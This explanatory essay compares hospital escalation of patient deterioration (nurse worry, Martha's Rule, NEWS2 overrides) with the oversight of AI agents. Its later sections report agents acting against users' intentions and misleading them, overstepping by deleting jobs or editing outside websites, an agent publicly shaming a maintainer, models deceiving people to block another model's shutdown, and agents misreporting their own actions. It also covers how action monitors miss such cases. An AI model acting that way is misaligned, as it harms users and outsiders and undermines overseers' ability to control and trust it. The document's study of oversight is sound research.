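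A nurse can be right to worry about a patient who never needs intensive care, since patients can deteriorate and recover without it. The researchers therefore had three reviewers, who did not know the nurse's rating, examine 492 cases in which the nurse had given a 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked for someone to come. In 380 cases (77%), at least two reviewers agreed that the patient was deteriorating significantly and would have benefited from a doctor's visit. Doctors and nurses on the panel were outvoted about equally often, so there was no sign that the nurse reviewers were siding with their colleagues.

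The 77% is a positive predictive value. It does not measure how many deteriorating patients the nurses missed, because the reviewers examined only cases the nurses had flagged.

Reviewers confirmed 68% of the cases flagged by nurses in their first year and 79% of those flagged by more experienced nurses, a difference that was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Ignoring first-year nurses would still be a mistake, since they were right about two-thirds of the time.

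A senior nurse also rated the patient in 611 patient-shifts, and the two nurses agreed 93% of the time on whether the patient was deteriorating. But nurses rated the great majority of patients as stable, so two nurses could agree most of the time without ever agreeing on which patients were deteriorating.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues conclude that nurses' worry is more accurate than most published early warning scores. But they did not calculate a score for the same patients, so they are comparing results from different hospitals, with different patients and outcomes. The likelihood ratio for worry, 17.8, is about twice the 8.8 for a NEWS2 total of 5 or more in Birmingham, but because of these differences, worry may not be twice as informative.

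### When worry causes the outcome

There is a further difficulty with these likelihood ratios. A worried nurse acts, and the action can produce the event that the study counts.

Nurses at the Mayo Clinic contacted a doctor or another clinician in 93% of cases when they raised a rating to 2, and in 98% at a rating of 4. A call to the rapid response team followed within 24 hours in 16% of cases after a rating of 2 or more, 37% after a 3 or more and 63% after a 4. Staff worry is the most common reason for calling such a team, so a study that treats the call as an outcome partly measures whether nurses act on their own opinions.

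A transfer to intensive care depends less directly on the nurse's worry because a doctor has to agree to it, but the doctor is often there because the nurse called. Suppose two patients are equally ill and both would recover on the ward. The nurse is worried about one of them, and the doctor who comes moves that patient to intensive care as a precaution. Nobody examines the other, who gets better. The researchers would count the nurse's worry as a correct prediction, although both patients were in the same danger.

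The bias can also work in the opposite direction, as it may have in Portsmouth. A patient who gets prompt treatment may never need intensive care, and the nurse's worry then counts as a false alarm. The ratio of 17.8 may contain both errors, and the study offers no way to separate them. Early warning scores have the same problem, since a high score also brings a doctor, but the nurse's opinion does not change the measurements behind the score.

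Cardiac arrests would be a less biased test because a nurse's worry can hardly cause one, but there were only seven, too few to analyse. The reviewers' figure of 77% is also less prone to this bias than the transfers are, because the reviewers judged the patient's condition rather than the staff's response, although they could see that response in the records.

### Worry with normal vital signs

Nurses in the Mayo study had to state their worry on a form at every shift. In ordinary practice, they have to decide to speak up, and many worries go unreported.

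*Surgical ward nurses' responses to worry* (2018) followed three surgical wards at a teaching hospital for a year. When nurses took routine vital signs, they also noted whether they were worried and why, using a checklist that covers nine of the ten groups in Douw and colleagues' review (all but "knowing without a reason"). They took 46,571 sets of vital signs, of which 18,727 were normal. Nurses recorded worry with 605 of the normal sets (3%) but called the doctor only 62 times. More than half of those calls led to an intervention the patient needed.

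This amounts to one call for about every 300 sets of normal vital signs, and most calls were useful. The single-sign trigger in Portsmouth would have needed nearly a thousand escalations to detect each additional outcome. This comparison is biased in the nurses' favour, because patients need an intervention far more often than they die, have a cardiac arrest or go to intensive care.

When nurses were worried about a patient, they usually did not call a doctor. If they had called every time, doctors would have received nearly ten times as many calls, and probably a smaller share would have been useful. But some of the patients they did not call about may have needed help. The researchers could not determine whether relying on worry leads nurses to call doctors too often.

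### A cohort of emergency calls

Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, studied 4,634 calls to the rapid response team at a large private hospital in São Paulo. They grouped the calls by the reason staff gave and looked up each patient's Modified Early Warning Score, an older score than NEWS2, from six hours before the call.

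| | Abnormal vital signs only | Both reasons | Nurse worry only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1,574 | 1,797 | 1,263 |
| Transferred to intensive care | 50% | 37% | 40% |
| Laboratory tests | 43% | 59% | 55% |
| Procedures | 17% | 25% | 17% |
| Score above 5 six hours earlier | 3.3% | 3.5% | 4.4% |

Worry alone prompted more than a quarter of the calls. Two in five of those patients went to intensive care and about three-quarters received medication, so nurses at this hospital were plainly not calling the team over trivial matters.

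Gentil and colleagues suggest that worry brings the team sooner, so fewer patients end up in intensive care. But their figures fit just as well if the patients with normal vital signs were less ill to begin with. The analysis adjusted for the score six hours before the call, which was low for nearly everyone, but not for how ill the patients were when the team arrived. Despite the paper's title, they say in its conclusion that the study cannot establish cause and effect.

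Patients escalated for both worry and abnormal vital signs went to intensive care less often than those escalated for abnormal vital signs alone, which is puzzling because two signs of danger should mean more danger than one. Perhaps worried nurses called at the first slight abnormality while other nurses waited for a severe one. Whatever the reason, the transfer rate is a poor measure of how strong a signal worry is. It also can't be used to estimate sensitivity or the false-positive rate, because every patient in the study had already been escalated.

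### Martha's Rule

Families can notice deterioration too, and in England they now have a formal way to act on it. Martha Mills, aged 13, developed sepsis in hospital and died in 2021. Staff had not responded to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if she had gone to intensive care earlier. The scheme that followed, described in NHS England's *Martha’s Rule*, lets patients, families and staff phone a dedicated number to ask for an urgent review by a different team. Patients and families are expected to speak to the ward's own team first, and to call if they feel nobody is addressing their concern. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse.

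Martha's Rule began in May 2024 at 143 hospital sites, and the NHS's standard contract requires every trust to have it in place by the end of March 2027. Emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026).

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) has the most detailed figures, covering 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026. The responding team decided whether each call concerned acute deterioration, a rapid worsening in the patient's physical health.

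| Caller | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff were right about deterioration twice as often as families, but families made so many more calls that they accounted for 65% of the deterioration cases. If hospitals had restricted the phone line to staff, the share of calls about deterioration would have risen from 32% to 60%, but nearly three-quarters of the deteriorating patients' calls would have gone unanswered.

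Of the 4,336 deterioration calls, 42% led to advice but no change in care, 45% to a change in treatment on the ward, and 13% (574 calls) to what NHS England calls a transfer of care. Only 200 of the 574 patients are listed as going to a high-dependency or intensive care unit, and many of the others were referred to a specialist.

The remaining 9,145 calls were false alarms in the sense used here, but few were pointless. Over a third led staff to deal with another clinical problem, such as a delayed test or late medication, and a similar number concerned poor communication or plans for discharge. NIHR PSRC Network's *DESERVE* (2026), the protocol for part of a national evaluation of Martha's Rule, reports that in many similar schemes elsewhere, most calls from patients and families were about something other than deterioration, while a small number concerned someone who needed critical care.

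The workload has so far been light. The 1,180 calls in March 2026 averaged between five and six per reporting site, while hospitals in England were admitting about 1.5 million patients a month. But use is still growing. Healthcare Today reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026 and more than 19,000 since the scheme began.

The share of calls about deterioration seems to be falling as more people use the line. It was 41% in NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme July 2025* (2025) and 31% across the 16,160 calls made by May 2026. The trend is uncertain because NHS England's *Martha's Rule 2026/27* (2026) advises against comparing one report with another. If it is real, people may be learning that calling also gets results for other problems.

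### Why 81% is not the score's miss rate

Since June 2025, hospitals have also reported whether the patient's early warning score would have triggered escalation anyway. For 2,255 deterioration calls, they had a score from before the call, and in 1,816 of these (81%) it would not have triggered escalation. The response to those 1,816 calls included 254 transfers of care and 994 other changes in treatment. NHS England concludes that Martha's Rule is identifying patients whose need for treatment would not have shown up in the score.

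The 81% is a share of the cases in which someone phoned the Martha's Rule number, so it is not the rate at which early warning scores miss deteriorating patients. People phone the number when they feel that nobody is responding. If a patient's score has crossed the threshold, a doctor or a critical care team has often come already, and the family has much less reason to call. Most of the patients whom the score caught are therefore missing from the data.

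Ronny Cheung, deputy chief medical officer at Guy's and St Thomas' in London, told the South West Londoner that the early warning score and the daily question to patients are meant to make a call unnecessary.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose 1,000 patients deteriorate, and the score flags 700 of them and misses 300. Staff attend to nearly all of the 700, so only 2% of their families call, making 14 calls. Nobody has come to see the other 300, and 20% of their families call, making 60. The score had not triggered in 60 of the 74 deterioration calls (81%). This would match the real published figure, even though the score missed only 30% of the patients.

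The general relationship is easiest to write in odds:

odds that the score had not triggered, among calls = odds that the score misses a deteriorating patient × *k*

Here *k* is how many times more likely a call is when the score has missed the patient than when it has flagged them. The published odds are 1,816 to 439, or about 4.1 to 1. The miss rate that this implies depends entirely on *k*:

| *k* | Implied miss rate |
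|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 3 | 58% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 20 | 17% |

The 81% is the true miss rate only if people are equally likely to call whether or not the score has already triggered help. Nobody has measured *k*. It could be below 1 if patients with high scores look so ill that their families call regardless, but the purpose of the scheme makes that unlikely.

The share of patients whose scores would not have triggered escalation also depends on how each hospital defines a trigger. NHS England defines standard escalation as a review by a critical care outreach team or an alternative that each hospital specifies. If a hospital sends this team only when the NEWS2 total reaches 7, it might record a total of 5 or 6 as not triggering, even though staff should have called a ward doctor. Out-of-date scores explain less of the share, which was still 77% when hospitals used the score taken at the time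 of the review instead of the earlier one.

The 254 transfers are better evidence for the scheme than the 81%. In each case, a patient's care was moved or referred after a call, although the last recorded score would not have prompted it. Staff would no doubt have found some of these patients a few hours later, when their vital signs worsened or a doctor made a routine round. The number who would have come to harm without the call is unknown.

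The score still carried some information about these patients. When it would have triggered, 90 of 439 calls (21%) led to a transfer, compared with 14% when it would not have. But the bias from the Mayo study applies here too, because the team that responds to the call also decides on the transfer. NHS England cautions that it does not publish these figures for statistical comparisons of escalation tools.

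For the national evaluation, hospitals are to record every outreach team review of a deteriorating patient, what triggered it, and how the patient was 24 hours later. They are to do this for one week between September and November 2026, and for two more weeks in 2027 and 2028. The records should let researchers compare patients found through Martha's Rule with those found through the score. Researchers still won't have a miss rate for either method, because the records will not include patients whom nobody reviewed.

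### People who do not speak up

Unlike vital signs, which can be measured in any patient, concern depends on someone being willing and able to voice it. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* summarises an interim study of three hospitals, which found barriers for groups including people who are isolated, have a cognitive impairment or struggle with English. In a survey of 2,047 members of the public, 32% had heard of Martha's Rule, and people with higher education were four times more likely to know about it.

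Patients from the most deprived fifth of areas accounted for 26% of deterioration calls but only 21% of hospital care episodes, so the calls do not show a simple bias towards the better off. Children under 16 were under-represented, with 7% of the calls and 9% of the episodes. Neither comparison adjusts for how ill the patients were, so a group with more calls may simply have had more emergencies.

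Staff can find it hard to speak up too. Nearly 2,000 calls came from hospital staff, who already had the usual ways of reaching a doctor. Martha's parents see these calls as clear evidence that hierarchy and some doctors' resistance to being challenged affect care every day.

The daily question is meant to reach patients who would not phone for help. Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff had asked it in 1,854 of the deterioration cases, and the answer was the reason for the call in 448 (24%). Of those calls, 80% led to a transfer or another change in treatment. NIHR PSRC Network notes that such questions have provided information that early warning scores do not capture, but that few clinical staff used one when researchers piloted it in Britain.

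## Who can raise concern about an AI agent

A nurse's worry is useful because the nurse is at the bedside, notices things the chart leaves out and can call a doctor. No single person is as well placed to raise concern about an AI agent. The candidates are the user who gave the task, the operator who runs the system, third parties affected by the agent's actions, other agents on the same job, and the agent itself.

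### The user who gave the task

The user knows what the request meant, while the monitor has to infer it. Anthropic describes a user who told an agent "cancel my job". The agent searched the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. The user would know at once whether it was the right job. The monitor has no access to the agent's search results, so it can't even determine whether the agent found the job's name or made it up.

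The same gap in knowledge explains many of the monitor's misses. One user asked an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the monitor took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In other cases it treated one earlier approval as standing permission. Anthropic tried rewording the monitor's instructions but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

Users' objections also determined which real cases were used to test the monitor. Its 17% miss rate is based on 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Oversteps that nobody noticed could not be included, so the miss rate for those is unknown.

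Users often stay silent because they aren't watching. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. An agent can also mislead a user who is watching. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

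### Volunteered concern and requested approval

A user who stops an agent without being asked is volunteering concern, at a moment they chose and for a reason. When a permission prompt appears, the software has chosen the moment, and the user has to give or refuse approval even if they have no opinion.

As Claude Code users gain experience, they seem to rely less on approving actions and more on raising concerns. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Over roughly the same range, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users intervening when something goes wrong instead of checking every step.

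However, users interrupt agents mostly for reasons other than danger. A model sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, and the most common was that the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The second most common was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common causes was explicitly about danger, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm.

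How users respond to an approval request depends on what they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. A plan describes the work in terms of the user's goal, while a permission prompt shows one command, often in the middle of other work. A developer may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts in a day.

This contrast does not prove that users are better at spotting danger in plans than in single commands. They may reject a plan because they prefer another design. Even a careful reviewer would approve most single commands, since most are harmless. Researchers have to show people dangerous commands to find out whether they notice them.

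### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers did this. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only the text of the dangerous prompt was fake, so approving it never ran anything harmful.

The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and the monitor blocked 89% of those. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a long session, while the monitor's blocking rate stayed flat. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the other cells of this table can be calculated by subtraction.

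| | Monitor blocked | Monitor allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

An either-positive rule, which stops a command if the person or the monitor flags it, would have caught 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.6%). The monitor alone caught 937 (89.0%), so adding human approval to every action would have stopped six more. A both-positive rule would have caught only the 137 commands that both flagged.

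The people added so little partly because they refused few commands, and partly because they tended to miss the same ones as the monitor, which were apparently harder for people too. If their refusals had been unrelated to the monitor's decisions, they would have refused 13.6% of the 116 commands it allowed, or about 16, but they refused six.

The experiment tested people only on dangerous commands, so it cannot give their false-positive rate. A rough substitute is the 3% of ordinary prompts that real users reject. With that figure, a refusal has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5 (13.6% / 3%) and an approval about 0.89 (86.4% / 97%), so an approval lowers the odds of danger by only about a tenth. Both ratios are imprecise because they mix paid testers with real users, but routine approval is clearly weak evidence that a command is safe.

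The testers also had no project of their own, so they lacked the user's main advantage, which is being able to notice when a command goes against what they meant. The dangerous commands were blatant, whereas the monitor's real misses tend to involve ambiguous consent. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published the results when it announced that the monitor would become the default.

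Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among the flagged sessions that Anthropic re-graded for severity, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and people who approve each step may be doing riskier work.

Both comparisons concern approval, and neither measures how often users would object unprompted or how often they would be right. The poor results for permission prompts are therefore not a reason to ignore a user who objects.

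### The operator

The operator, the company or team that runs the agent, can see records from many sessions at once and the load on shared systems. A user who sees the agent delete one old file may find that reasonable, but an operator who finds the same deletion in forty sessions has reason to investigate.

METR, which evaluates advanced AI models, lists 44 incidents. The agent did not effectively disable monitors or erase evidence from the logs in any of them. METR concludes that routine monitoring could catch all 44 if operators applied it. That condition is significant because a person or program has to read the logs to find a problem and raise the alarm.

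An operator who notices a problem may still choose not to report it. Of METR's 44 cases, 24 came from developers' own publications (21 from Anthropic and three from OpenAI), 18 from METR's tests, and two from companies that shared them anonymously. METR warns that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki in May and June 2026, and the activity went undetected until late August, according to *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the activity only after weeks of silence.

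### People outside the system

Outsiders can see what an agent does in places its own monitor doesn't cover. After the news about the German wiki, volunteers searched for similar posts elsewhere and traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. But Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) notes that much of this is unconfirmed, and that on most of these sites the volunteers could read the posts but didn't know who ran the agents.

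Families in English hospitals have a number to call under Martha's Rule, but someone who finds strange edits on a website may stay silent because they don't realise that an agent made them or don't know which company to tell. Even the right company may be unable to fix the problem alone. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

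Some people do report what they see, often on social media. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched X for posts containing screenshots or shared transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. They looked for signs that a system was acting against its user's intentions, concealing something, or both. Their search covered October 2025 to March 2026 and narrowed the posts in stages:

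| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search terms | 3,391,950 |
| Posts left after a quick screen by a language model | 183,420 |
| Posts that a stronger model judged to contain clear evidence | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removing duplicates | 698 |

The most serious incident was reported by someone who had never used the agent. Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library with about 130 million downloads a month. An agent submitted code to the project, and after the maintainers rejected the code, the agent published a blog post shaming Shambaugh. He described the episode on his own blog. The agent's owner later released its instructions, which had not been designed to produce this behaviour.

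Public posts add cases like these, which are rare in AI incident databases because those databases draw heavily on news reports. But posts are unreliable, since people can fake a screenshot or mistake an ordinary error for something worse. To test the model's scoring, two experts rated 52 posts. The model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.70 between the two experts. This suggests that the model scores posts about as well as a person does, but neither can verify what happened before the screenshot.

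Incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while posts that passed the quick screen rose by a factor of only 1.7. Misbehaviour may have become more common, or more people may have been running agents that could misbehave visibly. The count doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many users saw something similar and didn't post about it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which lets patients report suspected reactions to medicines. Individual Yellow Card reports may be wrong too, but together they can show where to investigate.

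### Other agents on the same job

Another agent can inspect the work in progress, run it and read the files, often faster than any person could. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents in a team act on the problems they could find this way. They compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They did this with five Anthropic models, running each arrangement about 30 times.

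In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. The budget covered treatment for only 14 patients, so any program that stayed within it would miss at least half the cases, and the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

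Teams usually chose a less safe balance than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's program had a sensitivity 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. The second task was to build a news recommender that balanced views against misinformation. On that task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results when working alone, or in a team on another task, therefore don't reliably predict how safely a team will work.

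To find out why, the researchers had a model read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams running on Mythos Preview were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix it once they knew. Each programmer was assigned a module and tended to work only on that. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders in a group fail to help in an emergency.

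Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on sepsis. Once the analysis accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. In the news task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and that share was not statistically significant.

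The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the manager appointed a programmer as safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. In another, the manager wrote down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. The table shows how many percentage points each arrangement gained over an ordinary team, across the five models.

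| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

A safety lead alone closed the average gap on sepsis but barely helped with the news recommender. The effect also varied by model, from a 79-point gain on sepsis with Mythos Preview to no gain with Opus 4.1. Combining the safety lead with the document was most reliable.

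In another version, which resembled a hospital's escalation rule, any programmer with a safety concern had to report it to the manager, who decided what to do. Neither this rule nor telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety closed the gap on sepsis. A likely reason is that agents cannot report a failure they haven't seen, and in these teams often nobody had run the finished program. An overseer who wants agents to raise concerns probably has to give one of them the job of looking for problems.

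These experiments used only Anthropic's models, and the agents were cooperating on a shared product. An agent that discovers misconduct may respond differently. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* tested models in staged scenarios and found that model families varied widely in how often they reported suspected misconduct to outsiders without being told to. Models may also protect one another. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that leading models have sometimes used deception to stop people from shutting down another model.

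### The agent itself

An agent has information about its work that its monitor may lack, including its search results and the reasoning it wrote before acting. It can raise a concern before it acts by stopping to ask the user. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 turns, 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation, and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

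An agent can also report on itself afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes training a model to produce a second output, separate from its answer, in which it admits any cheating or failure to follow instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, so an admission never lowers the reward for the original answer. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in. Because the system asks for the confession, it is more like the daily question hospital staff ask patients than a call from a worried relative.

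OpenAI reports that confessions made misbehaviour significantly more visible in its tests. But it also found that models failed to confess more often when they had broken an instruction out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. For example, an agent that has mistaken a shared branch for its own may report that it deleted its own branch and followed every instruction. The person most likely to catch that mistake is a colleague who was still using the branch.

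## Context that cancels an alarm

Context can remove escalations as well as add them. A nurse may know that a pulse of 40 is normal for a patient who runs marathons, and a user may confirm that the branch an agent is about to delete is old and no longer needed.

An overseer has to decide whether context can cancel an escalation or only add one. A one-way override allows judgement only to add escalations to those the score triggers, while a two-way override also allows it to remove them. Mistakes under a one-way override lead to unnecessary reviews. A two-way override can also lower sensitivity, because a reviewer may mistakenly clear a dangerous case that the score had caught. Some systems allow cancellation but make it harder than raising an alarm, as NEWS2 does by leaving the decision to someone more senior.

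### The case for cancelling

The classic example comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who compared expert judgement with statistical formulas. A formula puts the probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula has no term for broken legs because they were too rare to matter in its data. It may be right about nine in ten similar professors, but anyone who knows about the leg should ignore it. An override that can only raise scores could not correct this prediction, because the probability is already too high.

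Letting context cancel alarms could also save a lot of work. In Birmingham, about 49 in 50 NEWS2 totals of 5 or more were not followed by harm within a day. If context can only add escalations, what staff learn about their patients can only increase their workload, and reviewers miss more when they are tired.

The second pass of Anthropic's monitor runs only on actions the first pass flagged, so it can only confirm or cancel an alarm. In the company's tests, it cancelled about 95% of the first pass's false alarms and about 11% of its correct ones. Without the second pass, the monitor would have blocked roughly one in twelve ordinary actions.

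Staff may also cancel alarms whether or not the rules let them. Ede, Jeffs and colleagues (2019), in *A qualitative exploration of escalation of care in the acute ward setting*, describe 55 hours of observation on 12 wards of one NHS trust. Some nurses said they had not acted on abnormal readings because "that is usual for the patient". Staff did not always escalate again if a patient's readings stayed at the same abnormal level. On one ward, however, a nurse didn't know her patient had a high score. Unless staff record their reasons, nobody can later tell whether they cancelled an alarm deliberately or missed it, which is an argument for a formal procedure.

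### A correction built into NEWS2

NEWS2 applies one such correction automatically. Some people with chronic lung disease retain carbon dioxide, and too much oxygen can make this worse, so doctors usually aim for an oxygen saturation of 88–92% instead of the normal range. The original NEWS gave points for any saturation of 95% or below, so a patient within the target range could score 3. NEWS2 added a second scale for these patients, which gives no points for 88–92% and adds points for higher readings if the patient is on oxygen.

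A hypothetical patient on oxygen, whose other signs are all normal, shows how much the choice of scale can change the total. The total on both scales includes the 2 points for being on oxygen.

| Saturation | Total on the ordinary scale | Total on the second scale |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 2 |
| 97% | 2 | 5 |

The same fact about the patient therefore cancels one alarm and creates another.

In *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019) tested the change on 251,266 admissions to five English hospitals. They scored every set of vital signs both ways and checked whether the patient died within 24 hours. The table gives the results for a total score of 5 or more.

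| Patients | Sensitivity, ordinary scale | Sensitivity, second scale | False-positive rate, ordinary scale | False-positive rate, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide retention documented (1,394 admissions) | 90.7% | 80.9% | 42.2% | 31.2% |
| At risk of it because of a diagnosis (48,898) | 78.5% | 73.2% | 17.6% | 19.4% |
| Neither (202,094) | 72.0% | 73.5% | 6.4% | 12.6% |

In the documented group, the second scale removed about a quarter of the false alarms and about a ninth of the correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how a hospital weighs doctors' time against missed deaths. In the at-risk group, the scale was worse on both measures, as sensitivity fell and false alarms rose slightly. These patients had a diagnosis that makes carbon dioxide retention more likely, most often chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but most had no record of retention itself.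 Using the scale by mistake on everyone else would have roughly doubled the false alarms.

Pimentel and colleagues consider the loss of sensitivity a disadvantage. But the second scale was partly meant to stop staff from giving these patients too much oxygen, and a study of how well each scale predicts death cannot measure whether it achieved this.

### The Danish trial

No chart can include a correction for every exceptional case. Hospitals in eastern Denmark tried a more general approach, the Individual Early Warning Score, in which nurses adjust the NEWS total based on their own assessment of the patient. Nielsen, Schultz and colleagues, in *Adjusting Early Warning Score by clinical assessment*, let nurses add up to 6 points or subtract up to 4. Under the British thresholds, a nurse could raise a patient's total from 1 to 7, which is an emergency, or lower it from 7 to 3, which calls for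 routine monitoring. A total of 11 or more would remain an emergency even after the largest reduction.

*Clinical assessment as a part of an early warning score* (Nielsen, Langkjær and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which randomised eight whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Half started with the adjustable score and half with ordinary NEWS, and they swapped after six and a half months. The trial covered 90,964 patients who stayed longer than a day. It tested whether nurses' judgement could reduce the number of routine measurements without raising the death rate by more than 0.5 percentage points.

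Within 30 days, 4.6% of patients under the adjustable score died, compared with 4.3% under NEWS. The estimated difference was 0.22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.48. The adjustable score narrowly met the trial's standard for being no worse. The data are compatible both with no difference and with one extra death for roughly every 210 patients.

With the adjustable score, staff took 3.10 sets of measurements per patient per day instead of 3.14, which saves only one set per patient every 25 days. Mortality among surgical patients was higher under the adjustable score, and Nielsen and colleagues advise caution in using it for them.

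The trial does not show whether cancelling alarms causes harm, because its results combine upward and downward adjustments, and the benefit from added alarms could hide harm from cancelled ones. The hospitals using ordinary NEWS also had an override system, so the trial compared two ways of overriding a score and cannot show what happens without overrides.

Langkjaer, Bove and colleagues (2021), in *Nurses' Experiences and Perceptions of two Early Warning Score systems*, held focus groups with 45 nurses at six hospitals. The nurses said that patients often needed more or less observation than the NEWS protocol required, but those who could adjust the score felt that doing so departed from the protocol, and they feared making mistakes. They also had to trust each other's adjustments, because checking every one would have been stressful. They spoke most warmly of upward adjustments, which let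 a busy nurse tell the next shift that a patient was worse than the score indicated.

### Too many broken legs

The main evidence against two-way overrides comes from research on whether experts can improve on a formula. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989) reviewed nearly a hundred studies that compared experts with statistical formulas on the same prediction tasks. The formulas matched or beat the experts in virtually all of them.

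Experts did better when they could see the formula's answer, but usually still did worse than the formula alone. In one study the review describes, clinicians tried to recognise progressive brain dysfunction from test results. A formula was right in 83% of cases and experienced clinicians in 58%. When the clinicians also saw the formula's conclusion, they were right in 75%.

Meehl and his two co-authors accept the broken-leg example in their review, but they object that experts find too many exceptions and so overturn more correct conclusions than wrong ones. Real exceptions are rare, while almost every case has some unusual feature that could be mistaken for one. The three psychologists thought that experts might gain an advantage if they overrode the formula less often, but they noted that nobody had studied this properly.

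A language model can make the same mistake. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, Sharma (2026) had an AI agent review a fraud classifier's uncertain cases. The agent investigated 60 simulated mobile money transfers to which the classifier had assigned a fraud probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Half were fraudulent. For each transfer, the agent could look up the details, the classifier's score and the features that had most influenced it, the other accounts involved, and the most similar known cases. It then had to return "fraud", "not fraud" or "escalate", with its reasons.

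Treating every classifier score of 0.5 or more as fraud gave the right answer in 43 of the 60 cases, while the agent was right in 39. The agent overruled the classifier eight times, always to cancel a fraud verdict, and was wrong six times. It gave a coherent explanation each time. In one case, a withdrawal of 411,566.70 went to an account that had received money from nine senders, and the classifier put the probability of fraud at 0.677. The agent acknowledged both facts but cleared the transaction, which was fraudulent, because the nearest legitimate example was more similar to it than the nearest fraudulent one.

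The six-to-two result needs careful interpretation because half the sample was fraudulent by design. The classifier got 43 cases right, so it must have flagged 13 more frauds than legitimate transactions. An agent that cancelled flags at random would therefore have been wrong 64% to 88% of the time, depending on how many of each were flagged. The real agent was wrong 75% of the time. In live traffic, where fraud is rare, most cancellations would be right even if the agent made them at random.

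In these few cases, the agent's cancellations seem about as informative as chance. A likely reason, according to Sharma, is that all the agent's evidence came from the same classifier and data, so it had nothing like a report from the family doctor. The study used one model, one prompt and one run, and other set-ups may do better.

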